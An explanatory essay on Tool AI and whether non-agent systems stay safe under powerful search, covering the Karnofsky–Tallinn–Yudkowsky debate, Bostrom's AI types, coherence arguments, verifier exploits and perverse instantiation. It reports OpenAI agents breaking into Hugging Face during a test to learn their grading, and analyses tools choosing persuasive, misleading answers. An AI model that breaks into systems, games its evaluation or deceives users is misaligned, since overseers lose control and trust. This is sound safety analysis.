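# Tool AI: building systems without goals, and the dangers of powerful search

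## Tools, agents and search, and where the proposal came from

Tool AI is a proposal for building very capable artificial intelligence that works like ordinary software. A person gives the system a problem, the system computes an answer and displays it, and the person decides what to do with the answer. The system has no goal of its own. People usually contrast it with an agent, which chooses and carries out actions to bring about some outcome. A route planner that shows a driver the fastest way to the airport is a tool, while a self-driving car that takes her there is an agent.

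Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in 2011 and 2012, in an argument with people who expected advanced AI to be dangerous. They worried mostly about agents. An agent much better than people at planning might pursue a goal slightly different from the one its makers meant, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. Karnofsky thought people could get much of the benefit of such AI without building agents. His critics doubt that leaving out the goal is enough. A useful tool has to search through a huge number of possible answers, and they suspect that a strong enough search would create the same danger.

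### Search, success criteria and verifiers

Search here means any process that goes through possible solutions, directly or by shortcuts, to find one that scores well. Suppose a route planner has three routes from a house to an airport: 42 minutes by motorway, 47 by the ring road and 65 through the centre. The program scores each route by travel time and displays the fastest. If the driver hates motorways, she changes a setting, and the program scores the routes again and displays the ring road route instead.

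Anyone could do this by hand for three routes, but not for all the routes across a city. On a square street grid, a driver who has to go 10 blocks east and 10 blocks north has 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 possible routes, even if she never doubles back. At 20 blocks each way, there are about 138 billion. A planner can avoid listing them all by keeping only the fastest way found so far to each crossing, which leaves it with 441 crossings to deal with at 20 blocks each way. Harder problems require rougher shortcuts, which are faster but may miss the best solution. In all these cases, the program returns an answer that no programmer wrote down beforehand.

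The success criterion defines a good answer, either as a formal test that a solution must pass or as a score that it should maximise. The planner's criterion is travel time. If the score doesn't include noise on a street with a school, noise doesn't affect which route the planner chooses. A problem is formally specified when its criterion is exact enough for a computer to apply, and the program that applies the criterion to a proposed solution is called a verifier.

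The clearest examples come from mathematics. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language made for the purpose, which checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof working with Claude, the company's AI model. It is 17 million lines long (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and announced the next day that every step was valid.

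Nobody had to take Claude's word for the proof or understand how Claude had found it. But Yates pointed out on the day of the announcement that experts would still have to check that the theorem proved in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis. A verifier applies the criterion it has, and people have to make sure that criterion is the right one. For much of what people would like from AI, such as a good treatment for a patient or a good policy for schools, nobody has a criterion that a verifier could apply.

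Two more terms come up throughout the debate. Superintelligence is Nick Bostrom's word for an intellect far above the best human minds in practically every field. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, a person or a program gives the result a score, called the reward, and the training process makes high-reward behaviour more likely. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe it as a standard way of training an AI for new tasks "through goal-seeking behavior". This matters for Tool AI because the reward often depends on what the system's outputs bring about. A system trained this way may become goal-directed, meaning that its outputs are selected for their effects on the world, even though no programmer wrote a goal into it.

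### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, sorted possible advanced AIs into four types in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 15* (2014) summarises the first three. Of the examples below, the pocket calculator is Bostrom's, and a member of Grace's online reading group suggested the robot and the trading system.

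| Type | What defines it | A small-scale case |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | It does nothing but answer questions | A pocket calculator |
| Genie | It carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one | An industrial robot |
| Sovereign | It acts on its own in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range | An automated trading system |
| Tool | It is "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour" | A route planner |

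Bostrom distinguishes oracles, genies and sovereigns by what they do and how often they stop for human input, but he defines a tool by what its builders intended, so the types overlap. An oracle can be a tool that simply computes answers, or a full agent with goals whose only permitted action is to answer. Much confusion in the early debate came from this overlap, because one side pictured an oracle as an agent locked in a box and the other pictured something like a calculator.

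Grace proposed two separate scales instead. Goal-directedness is the extent to which an AI acts according to a set of preferences, and oversight is the degree to which people have a continuing say in what it does. Most tools that people imagine score low on goal-directedness and high on oversight. But Grace could also imagine "autonomous tools", such as a program that reads scientific papers all day and writes popular science books without trying to achieve anything by them.

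Bostrom did not put much weight on the boundaries either. He thought each type could more or less imitate the others, so they did not differ in what they could ultimately do. For example, a genie will serve as an oracle if its owner only orders it to answer questions. He saw the types as different approaches to keeping control, and thought the safest one was less obvious than it seems.

Bostrom's definition of a tool also doesn't rule out goal-directed behaviour, because a system can show such behaviour without being designed for it. He expects powerful search to cause trouble in two ways. The search may return a plan that meets the criterion in a way nobody intended and that does harm once someone carries it out. The search process may also start to make plans of its own while working on a hard enough problem, for example to get more computing power.

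### How the proposal developed

On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. Karnofsky was evaluating the Singularity Institute, a small research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and that Tallinn thought well of. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the transcript and six weeks of emails that followed the call.

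Karnofsky asked why a computer that can work out the consequences of different actions could not just report them. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself would have to be safe, since a system might, for example, turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or test its answer. Within three days Karnofsky had reduced his idea to a two-line program that computes a prediction and prints it, and soon afterwards he compared it to Google Maps. Tallinn thought such a program would be unstable in a different way, because somebody could easily connect it to a simple "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next step towards some goal and carries out each answer.

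Karnofsky and Tallinn did not settle the matter. Near the end of their exchange, Tallinn restated Karnofsky's view as three conditions: the first general AI would be of the Google Maps kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to build an AI of another kind. He put the chance of all three holding at less than 10 per cent, and probably less than 1 per cent. Karnofsky said he would have put his position differently but agreed that Tallinn had captured its main intuitions.

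The word "tool" rarely appears in these emails, where Karnofsky mostly writes of a "Google Maps AGI" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people in all areas). Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the term to a July 2011 discussion of the exchange, and adds that somebody had probably proposed the idea before. Bostrom's classification had only three types when Tallinn quoted it from the unpublished book in May 2011, and did not yet include tools.

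In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, and his second objection was that it had neglected tools. In that part, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he argued that practically all existing software can run as a tool, so people should expect the same of general AI until someone gives a reason not to. He found little in the institute's writings that addressed the possibility. The closest was an older passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, who held that even a machine that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky thought this claim was vague.

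Yudkowsky replied within a few months. He argued that most of the old difficulties return when someone tries to specify mathematically what a program that only makes suggestions should compute and how it should explain the result to its user, even though such a program sounds safe when described in English. He thought building one safely would take much the same specialists as building a safe agent. He also denied that the institute had overlooked something obvious, since pioneers of the field such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not thought of tools as the answer either. Two years later, Bostrom's chapter placed the proposal in the standard classification, along with the two worries described above.

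K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started from how people actually develop AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a growing collection of AI services that each perform some task, some of which develop new services. Together they could in time provide everything that people hope to get from a single superintelligent agent. Agents would be one kind of product among others and not a "necessary engine of progress". Drexler's idea is broader than Karnofsky's because it concerns a whole industry rather than one program, and because he expected the services to speed up AI research itself.

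The most developed version today is Scientist AI, which deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as an AI trained to explain and predict the world without acting in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a formal argument that, under stated assumptions, this training would rarely produce a dangerous system.

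In 2012 Karnofsky could treat tools as the normal case because, in the software he knew, one piece of code calculated the best action and another executed it, and a programmer could leave out the second piece. A large language model learns its behaviour in training; nobody writes it piece by piece. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues worry about "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that a model may pick up from imitating human writing or from reinforcement learning. If they are right, engineers will have to work to get the kind of tool that Karnofsky expected to get by default.

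### Why the question matters in 2026

In an email of 17 May 2011, Tallinn proposed a test for anyone who believed they had designed a safe oracle. The test was to ask what the oracle would do with a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve), and what mechanism would guarantee that the computation had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky agreed that someone who feared their oracle was unsafe could reasonably ask this, and said no more about it.

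It was a thought experiment then, but in 2026 mathematicians give AI systems questions of about that difficulty and get proofs back. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. Williams asked under his headline whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

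Problems like these seem well suited to a tool, because the criterion is exact, a verifier exists, and the answer is only text. Yet the companies with the most powerful systems sell most of them as agents, and in early 2025 Bengio and colleagues were already writing that the leading firms were concentrating on systems that plan, act and pursue goals across almost every task people can do. Anyone who wants the proofs without the agents needs to know whether a system that isn't an agent can find them. The Riemann proof does not settle this, because the proof-checkers checked all 17 million lines of the result but not the kind of process that produced them.

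## The case for AI that works like ordinary software

Karnofsky built his case on software that people already use. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces it in full, with Google Maps as the main example. It comes down to four premises:

1. Existing software, including software with specialised AI in it, works by scoring options and displaying the results.
2. Working out the best action is a separate step from carrying it out, so a programmer can leave out the carrying out.
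3. A program that only displays its results has no reason to deceive the people who read them.
4. Such a program would still be extremely useful.

If all four hold, a general AI could also run as a tool and give people most of what they want from it with much less danger. Besides Google Maps, Karnofsky listed Google Search, Siri, the chess program Rybka and Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson had to speak its answers on television, but he pointed out that it could instead display its top candidates with a score for each.

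### Calculating an action and executing it

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, based on an existing data set D. The agent then executes A. The tool instead summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also give a high P. For a drive to the airport, D is the map and the traffic reports, A is a route, and P is a score that rises as the travel time falls. A self-driving car, which is an agent, and a phone, which is a tool, can run the same calculation.

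He had already sent Tallinn a more detailed version in 2011, written as pseudocode, which is program text for people to read. Utility here is a number measuring how good an outcome is.

| Line of the program | What it does |
|---|---|
| `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` | Works out what the user wants, about as well as a person would, and turns it into a scoring rule |
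| `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions` | Goes through a fixed list of actions, one by one |
| `$action_outcome = prediction_function($action, $data)` | Predicts the outcome of the action from a fixed data set, larger than any human could process |
| `$utility = utility_function($action_outcome)` | Scores the predicted outcome |
| `if ($utility > $leading_utility)` | If the score beats the best so far, stores the score and the action |
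| `report($leading_action)` | Displays the winning action in an interface like that of Google Maps, where the user can look at its parts and see predictions for different times and assumptions |

The program contains a utility function, but that function comes from the user's request, and the program uses it only to rank a list. Karnofsky thought it was a "category error" to describe such a program as wanting something. If a programmer replaced `report` with `execute`, the same code would be an agent. He also suspected, without high confidence, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring possible actions before taking any of them, and that a programmer could therefore always make the program stop before it acts.

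### How much software only displays its results

Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had looked only at programs that advise people, which are a small and unusually visible part of all software. A computer reallocates memory without asking its owner. A car adjusts its fuel mixture and corrects a skid without first making a suggestion, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Yudkowsky thought engineers more often leave the person out, because human advice costs too much or adds too little.

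This is a good objection to the claim about most software, but a weaker one to the claim about what is possible. Karnofsky wrote that all the programs he knew of could easily run as tools. That is true of Watson. A fuel controller could also run as a tool, but this would be pointless because the engine would have turned over dozens of times before the driver had read the first suggestion.

Bostrom raised a different problem in *Superintelligence*, which is that today's software may be safe because it is weak. A program that can't find a dangerous plan won't return one, whatever its design. A long record of harmless route planners is therefore poor evidence about the safety of a program that could find far better plans than people can.

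Chess engines offer a partial test of this, because they are much stronger than any human player. Nobody has caught one shutting down other programs on the computer to free up memory for its calculations. This is probably because the engine searches only through chess moves, which don't include interfering with other software. The Slate Star Codex *Book Review* of Drexler's 2019 report similarly argues that a superintelligent Google Translate might capture subtleties that native speakers miss and handle complicated puns across languages, but would still be a translation app.

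So current software may be safe as much because it is narrow as because it is weak. This does little to support Karnofsky's proposal, because he proposed a general-purpose tool. Its `$all_possible_actions` would have to include plans for almost anything.

Even a narrow search can have effects outside its subject. In an online debate about chess engines, one participant described how a self-taught engine might learn to make other programs shut down without having any representation of them. If the engine searches very widely early in a game, it may use up the computer's memory, and the operating system may then shut down other programs to free memory. The engine can then search further and win more often, so training reinforces the wide early search. This is a thought experiment, although the participant had seen Linux shut down the wrong programs when memory ran out.

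### Four parts that nobody had explained

Yudkowsky's main reply was about the parts of the pseudocode that Karnofsky had treated as given. He counted four "magical" components, meaning that nobody had yet described how they would work. They were a component that works out what the user wants, a model of the world that predicts the consequences of actions, a planner that finds a good action without trying them all, and a component that explains the result to the user.

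Take the planner first. Karnofsky's program goes through every possible action, and no real program could do that for an interesting problem. Yudkowsky's example was A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding routes. For each crossing it reaches, A* computes a total

f = g + h

where g is the travel time from the start to that crossing and h is an estimate of the time from there to the destination. It always continues from the crossing with the lowest f. As long as h is never too high, the route it ends up with is the fastest one.

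On a large map this can take too long, so programmers may use weighted A*, which multiplies h by a factor w greater than 1. The program favours crossings that look close to the destination and usually finishes sooner, but it only guarantees a route that takes at most w times as long as the fastest one. For the three airport routes of 42, 47 and 65 minutes, a w of 1.2 gives a limit of 42 × 1.2 = 50.4 minutes, so the driver may get the 47-minute route but never the 65-minute one.

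The answer depends on the search method as well as the success criterion. Yudkowsky expected this to matter much more for a general AI. It wouldn't come near the best possible answer to most problems, and which good answer it gave would depend on details of its algorithms unrelated to the user's request.

His other example was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check a solution and count the moves, so the criterion is clear, but there is no perfect measure of how far a scrambled cube is from a solved one. By Yudkowsky's count, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They did it by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing new algorithms. An AI that improved on their work would have to do original computer science and write its own code, rather than just loop through a list.

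The last line of the program, `report`, leaves out a similar amount of work. If a chess engine recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Whether users can judge answers like that is a large, separate question.

Large language models now provide rough versions of all four components. They usually interpret requests correctly, and they can predict a good deal about the world, make plans, and generate fluent, though not always truthful, explanations of their output. However, all these abilities come from the same set of learned numbers, and programmers cannot identify a separate part of the model that reports the results of its calculations.

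The separation that Karnofsky relied on still exists outside the model. A language model only produces text, and the ordinary code around it, called a scaffold, determines whether that text goes to a screen or runs as a command. A programmer can therefore still choose `report` over `execute`, but she can no longer read the calculation line by line to see what it maximises.

### Whether a tool could have a reason to deceive

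Karnofsky wrote that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but that there was no reason to expect it to trick anyone on purpose. Whether he was right depends on what the program predicts. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that `prediction_function` could predict either what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the program gives that action as its answer.

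Grace later explained why this makes such a difference, using the example of a search for ways to make many paperclips. Suppose, for illustration, that plan A would produce 1,000 paperclips but sounds so bad that there is only a 1 per cent chance that anyone would carry it out. Plan B would produce 600 and sounds so good that the chance is 90 per cent. A program that scores plans by what they would produce if someone carried them out ranks A first. A program that scores messages by what would happen after it displayed them gives A 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 and B 600 × 0.9 = 540, so it displays B. Persuasiveness affects the score only in the second program, so only that program's search favours misleading people.

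Karnofsky's argument holds for a program that scores plans. The program may still return a plan with terrible side effects, but it won't have picked the plan for hiding them.

The program also needs a criterion for choosing its explanation, and Yudkowsky's worry about turning harmless English into mathematics applies here too. A natural criterion would be to choose whichever explanation brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth, but the program would then be selecting its words for their effect on a person's mind.

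He borrowed an example of what could go wrong from one of Karnofsky's readers. Someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that nothing can be done and that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and ends their life. This technically satisfies the request, because the prediction was accurate and the disease is gone at no cost. Google Maps avoids this problem because it draws every route in the same way, regardless of how the driver will react. A general tool would need some equally fixed way to present its results, or else a criterion for good explanations that doesn't reward effects like the patient's suicide.

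Some people also told Karnofsky that a tool would have to act in the world to collect data for its predictions. He answered that a tool takes its data set as given. If more data would help, it can display a proposal to collect some, with reasons, for people to decide on. Once reviewers found that a certain kind of proposal was always fine, they could let the program collect that kind of data by itself.

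Hardly anyone disputes that a tool like this would be useful. Karnofsky thought it might even help people work out how to build a safe agent, because they could inspect its reasoning and test a proposed utility function before giving it to an agent. People disagree about whether it would be useful enough to choose over an agent.

### What it means to have no goal

It is harder than it seems to say what it means for a system to have no goal. Karnofsky remarked in passing that one could fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps, "as to any set of actions", although no such function drives the program. Six years later, this remark became central to a debate about whether an intelligent system can do without goals.

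Many people in AI safety thought it couldn't, because of coherence arguments. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap she likes. She starts with a cherry. A trader swaps her cherry for a banana, the banana for an apple and the apple for a cherry, charging a cent each time. She is back where she started and has lost three cents. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few simple axioms, one of which rules out such circles, chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, which means giving each outcome a number and taking the option with the highest average, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

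The argument then goes that a superintelligence wouldn't let people exploit it, so it would maximise expected utility, so it would pursue some goal with great skill. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted the theorem in 2018 but rejected the step from maximising to having a goal. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let π(h) be what a given system in fact does next. Now define a utility function for each possible action a:

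U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

The system earns 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would earn less, so it maximises U perfectly. This is true of every system, including a robot that only twitches at random and, for that matter, a rock. (If a system can stop running, the definition needs a small repair. A system that switches itself off at step 3 earns 3 in total, and it could have earned more by skipping that one action and staying on. The repair is to pay nothing after the first deviation.)

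A function like this fits every system, so we learn nothing about a particular system from finding one that fits it. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah concluded that a superintelligence need not have goals or preferences, because a programmer could write an algorithm that selects actions without rating their consequences. He claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule out such a superintelligence, not that he knew how to build one.

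One of his readers suggested logic programs as the standard example. They use a database of facts to try to prove or disprove a statement. Shah agreed, but added that if someone asks such a program which action would maximize some function, and then carries out that action, the resulting behaviour is goal-directed. Tallinn had made a similar point to Karnofsky about "master" programs in 2011.

Shah's claim was only about what is possible. He thought a superintelligence would quite likely be goal-directed anyway, because of economic efficiency. He now thinks this is even more likely, because deep reinforcement learning seems to him a more plausible route to powerful AI than it did then.

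Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objected that the argument is about what is logically possible, when the important question is what is probable. Even if the need to be coherent rules out no behaviour, it might make some behaviour more likely. She also thought that what happens inside a system matters. Two parked cars with a couple in each might look the same from outside, even if one couple is happy to sit there and the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. But the couple in conflict will hopefully settle it and drive off.

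Grace expects something similar in an AI with conflicting preferences. In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then saves $1 by giving up everything except the evenings. Although an observer could always say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence, it may really want its user to have both a good membership and money, and merely weigh the two differently each time. In that case, the assistant or its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency. The repaired assistant will waste less and pursue a consistent goal more strongly.

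She doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. Her most important qualification for Tool AI is that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a system that has nothing like preferences, such as a route planner.

More recently, a critic of Shah's argument argued that reinforcement learning usually scores a system on later results. A system that wastes energy running in circles scores poorly, so training removes that behaviour, whatever utility function might fit it. Another participant replied that the case for danger has two steps. The first is to show that the system's goals concern outcomes, and the second is to infer that a highly capable version would seek things like resources and control.

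Distinguishing the effects of rationality from those of training seems the best way to resolve the disagreement. Shah showed that rationality alone doesn't make a system pursue particular outcomes, but training for outcomes can, and companies already train their models that way. Someone who wants a tool therefore can't rely on Shah's argument for safety and has to pay attention to how the system is trained.

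A rough test for goals is still useful, and *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* offers one, which is whether it helps to model the system as a maximiser. This doesn't help with the twitching robot, because an observer would have to know every twitch in advance to write down the utility function. It does help with a chess engine, because an opponent who can't guess the engine's next move can still predict that it will win.

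### Scores for answers and scores for the state of the world

The test of usefulness doesn't say which goals are worrying. For that it helps to ask what a system's score depends on. Some scores depend only on the question x and the answer y, and can be written as S(x, y). If x is a mathematical statement, S might be 1 if y is a valid proof of x and 0 if it isn't. The score would be the same if nobody ever read the proof. Other scores depend on the state of the world after the system has produced its answer. They take the form

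E[ V(w) | the system outputs y ]

which is the average value V of the states w that might follow if the system outputs y. The profit of a trading program is a score of this kind. Such a program can score better by changing something outside itself, while for the proof there is nothing outside to change.

The same product can move from one kind of score to the other. A member of Grace's reading group imagined a route planner that learns from tracking where drivers go and gives different drivers different recommendations to reduce traffic jams. The screen would look the same, but "Give me a route from X to Y" would then mean something like "steer me, together with everyone else, so that traffic flows well". If drivers who never arrive don't count against the planner, it might learn to recommend routes with more accidents.

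The table compares five systems on four features that people associate with having goals. "Language model" here means a bare model that answers one message at a time, and "coding agent" means such a model inside a scaffold that lets it run commands.

| System | What it scores | Does it model the world? | Does it act unprompted? | Does it keep state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Nothing | No | No | At most a number in its memory |
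| Route planner | Routes, by travel time | Roads and traffic | No, though it may suggest a new route during a trip | Settings and the current trip |
| Chess engine | Positions, by how good they are for its side | Only the board and the opponent's possible replies | No, it waits for its turn | Usually for one game |
| Language model | Possible next words, by probability | Yes, through patterns learned from text | No | Only the text of the conversation |
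| Coding agent | Next words, and often whether its code passes tests | Yes, including files and the effects of its own commands | Yes, from the first instruction until the task ends | Yes, in files, notes and the code it has changed |

No single property separates tools from agents. Plenty of ordinary software acts unprompted, such as a script that checks a server every night and emails someone if it is down. Even a word processor keeps state. A language model has a broader model of the world than a trading program, but only the trading program acts to achieve an outcome.

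A chess engine is fully goal-directed within the game, since it searches through future positions for ones that its moves can bring about. But it represents nothing beyond the board. A player who only wants advice can have it display the best moves with their scores. It is then a tool in Karnofsky's sense, although the calculation is the same.

Language models are the hardest case. The first stage of training scores the model on how much probability it gave to the word that came next in some text, so it scores only the model's outputs. Later training often rewards replies that people like. This scores an effect on people, even though the model still produces only text. A programmer can also turn such a model into a coding agent without further training, by writing a scaffold, and this changes all the entries in that row at once.

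### Whether AI systems want anything

Drexler (2025) thinks people go wrong earlier, when they imagine an advanced AI as a kind of organism. *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, an essay from his newsletter AI Prospects, starts from the principle that what survives selection determines what exists. Evolution selects whole organisms. Every animal alive comes from an unbroken chain of copied DNA going back billions of years, so its ancestors had to stay alive to do anything else.

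Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on its tasks, and researchers select the architectures, training methods and data that give good results. The model's own survival is not an objective in either process. Drexler concludes that AI systems have "responsive agency" by default, meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. A product may combine dozens of models that run briefly and stop, and many copies of one system may share what each has learned, so there is often no lasting individual that could preserve itself.

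He compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing at the expense of their fitness in the wild. The comparison leads him to a different fear, that systems selected to please people may do great harm by succeeding at it, as social media algorithms do when they maximise engagement and produce addiction and polarisation. To keep powerful AI under control, he suggests organising it the way people organise large projects. Some systems would draft plans, people would choose among them, other systems would carry out limited tasks, and others would check the results. He says this would reduce the risks without removing them.

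Drexler's disagreement with Bostrom is smaller than his title suggests. He accepts that systems that act on final goals have reasons to stay switched on and gather resources, and denies only that an intelligent system must have such goals. He also lists ways AI systems could come to pursue goals: reinforcement learning in an environment, imitation of the people in their training text, architectures that maintain goals, and economic pressure. He calls this "contingent" agency, and thinks developers and governments can deal with it because it comes from particular choices.

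He argues that a reward in reinforcement learning is an adjustment to a model's parameters, not something the model collects, so training a system to win a game is not the same as training it to want to play. This is correct but incomplete, because a system trained on long tasks may still learn to push towards outcomes, whether or not it cares about rewards. The essay makes a strong case that AI systems don't inherit an animal's instinct to survive. It is less reassuring about the systems that companies sell in 2026, because most of the exceptions he lists are now ordinary practice.

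*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, written by a sympathetic reader, describes a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as a cornerstone of Drexler's view of AI. It says most people readily see today's AI as technology, but not when the conversation turns to superintelligence. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly argues that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models.

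The dispute sharpened after July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, believes the break-in was part of a strategy to understand how they would be graded. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Salvaggio (2026) cites this explanation as an example of the industry's habit of reading intentions into whatever a model does.

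Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* defends a weak sense of "wants", taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In this sense, we can say that an AI wants a reward if that helps to predict what it will do. The mistake is to assume that an AI that wants something must resemble a human in every respect. People who assume this may wrongly conclude that an AI won't go to great lengths for a stupid test because no human would. Or they may refuse to say that an AI wants anything because it isn't human, and so lose a useful prediction. The weak sense is the one that matters for safety, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the agents had anything like a desire.

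The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) argues in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but that these come from outside, while living things have their own. He doesn't think biology is essential to the difference and sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could develop in the same direction. His distinction bears on how people should treat AI systems, but it is less reassuring about what they might do, because a system can pursue a purpose from outside as hard as one of its own.

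Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, goes further in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He agrees that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or scaffold tries to give them some. But he thinks this is linked to their difficulty in completing long tasks, and expects both to change together. One reader objected that he could think up plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. Another replied that someone may be able to plan for an outcome without wanting it, but the original question was whether anyone could do so without wanting anything at all.

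Karnofsky's program can pick the best action from a list without wanting anything. But a system that works on a proof for weeks has to notice when an approach has failed, try another and keep going until it has the proof. Soares would count that persistence as wanting something. Drexler would call it responsive agency and add that it ends with the task.

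## Solutions that fit the stated problem and miss the intended one

A search returns whatever scores best on the success criterion. If the criterion leaves out something its designers care about, or if the verifier applies it wrongly, the best-scoring answer may pass the test without being what they wanted. This is the first kind of trouble Bostrom expected from powerful search, and it can happen in a program with no goals.

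Suppose an engineer asks a program for the lightest steel bridge that can carry 40 tonnes, but her load test only pushes straight down. Braces against side winds add weight and don't help in the test, so the program leaves them out. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in 2014 that when a score depends on only some of the variables in a problem, a program that optimises the score will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. In this example, that variable is the bridge's strength against side winds, which ends up close to zero.

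### Perverse instantiation and infrastructure profusion

*Superintelligence 12*, another instalment of Grace's reading guide, summarises two severe forms of this that Bostrom named. In a perverse instantiation, an AI does what people asked for, but the easiest way to do it is one that they didn't foresee and that does great harm. For example, an AI asked to make people smile manipulates their facial muscles instead of making them happy. The idea is as old as King Midas, and a science fiction story applied it to machines in 1947. Genies in stories often twist a wish on purpose to teach the wisher a lesson, but a search can produce the same kind of result without any motive if its criterion omits something people want.

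Infrastructure profusion means that an AI turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense. Even a modest goal can lead to this. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent's only goal is for ten paperclips to exist. After making ten, it may be 99.9 per cent sure that it has counted correctly. More sensors and computers could raise that to 99.99 per cent, and because the agent values nothing else, it has no reason to stop there. In another example, an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis. The proof that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 didn't need such resources, but this hardly tests Bostrom's argument, which is about an agent that has the proof as its final goal and can seize the resources.

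Both examples involve agents, and only perverse instantiation applies easily to tools. A program that prints an answer and stops doesn't build anything, but if asked for a plan to make people smile, it may still rank the facial muscle plan first. The user would presumably notice and reject that plan, so with a tool the danger depends on how easily people can recognise an unintended solution.

People often object that a very intelligent system would know what they meant. Bostrom replies that it would know, but its goal would still be the one people gave it, not the one they had in mind. A member of the reading group wasn't convinced. He suggested telling an AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. If the AI can't understand the second half of that instruction, he argued, there is no reason to think it can understand "make 10 paperclips"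 either.

Language models have partly proved him right, because they usually understand such requests. But understanding only helps if it affects which answer is chosen. When a program scores thousands of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, the scoring code determines the choice, however well the model understood the request.

### How a longer search finds rarer flaws

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the verifier and gets the top score. If a search draws n candidates at random, the chance that it meets at least one of these is

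1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with p = 1/10,000.

The middle column of the table shows the result. The last column shows the result with a repaired verifier, which only one candidate in 10 million can still exploit.

| Candidates | Flaw open to 1 in 10,000 | Flaw open to 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 1% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 63% |

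A tester who tries 100 candidates will probably miss the flaw, but a search through 100,000 will almost certainly find it. Because the flawed candidate gets the top score, the search may well return it. So a verifier that has worked well for years with a weak search may fail as soon as someone connects a stronger one.

The winner is also more likely to be an unintended solution when the problem is harder. If one candidate in 10,000 gets the top score by exploiting a flaw in the verifier, and one in 100 gets it by genuinely solving the problem, then about 99 per cent of top-scoring candidates are genuine. If only one in a million is a genuine solution, about 99 per cent of top-scoring candidates are exploits. A top score from a flawed verifier is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, which are the ones for which people most need a powerful search.

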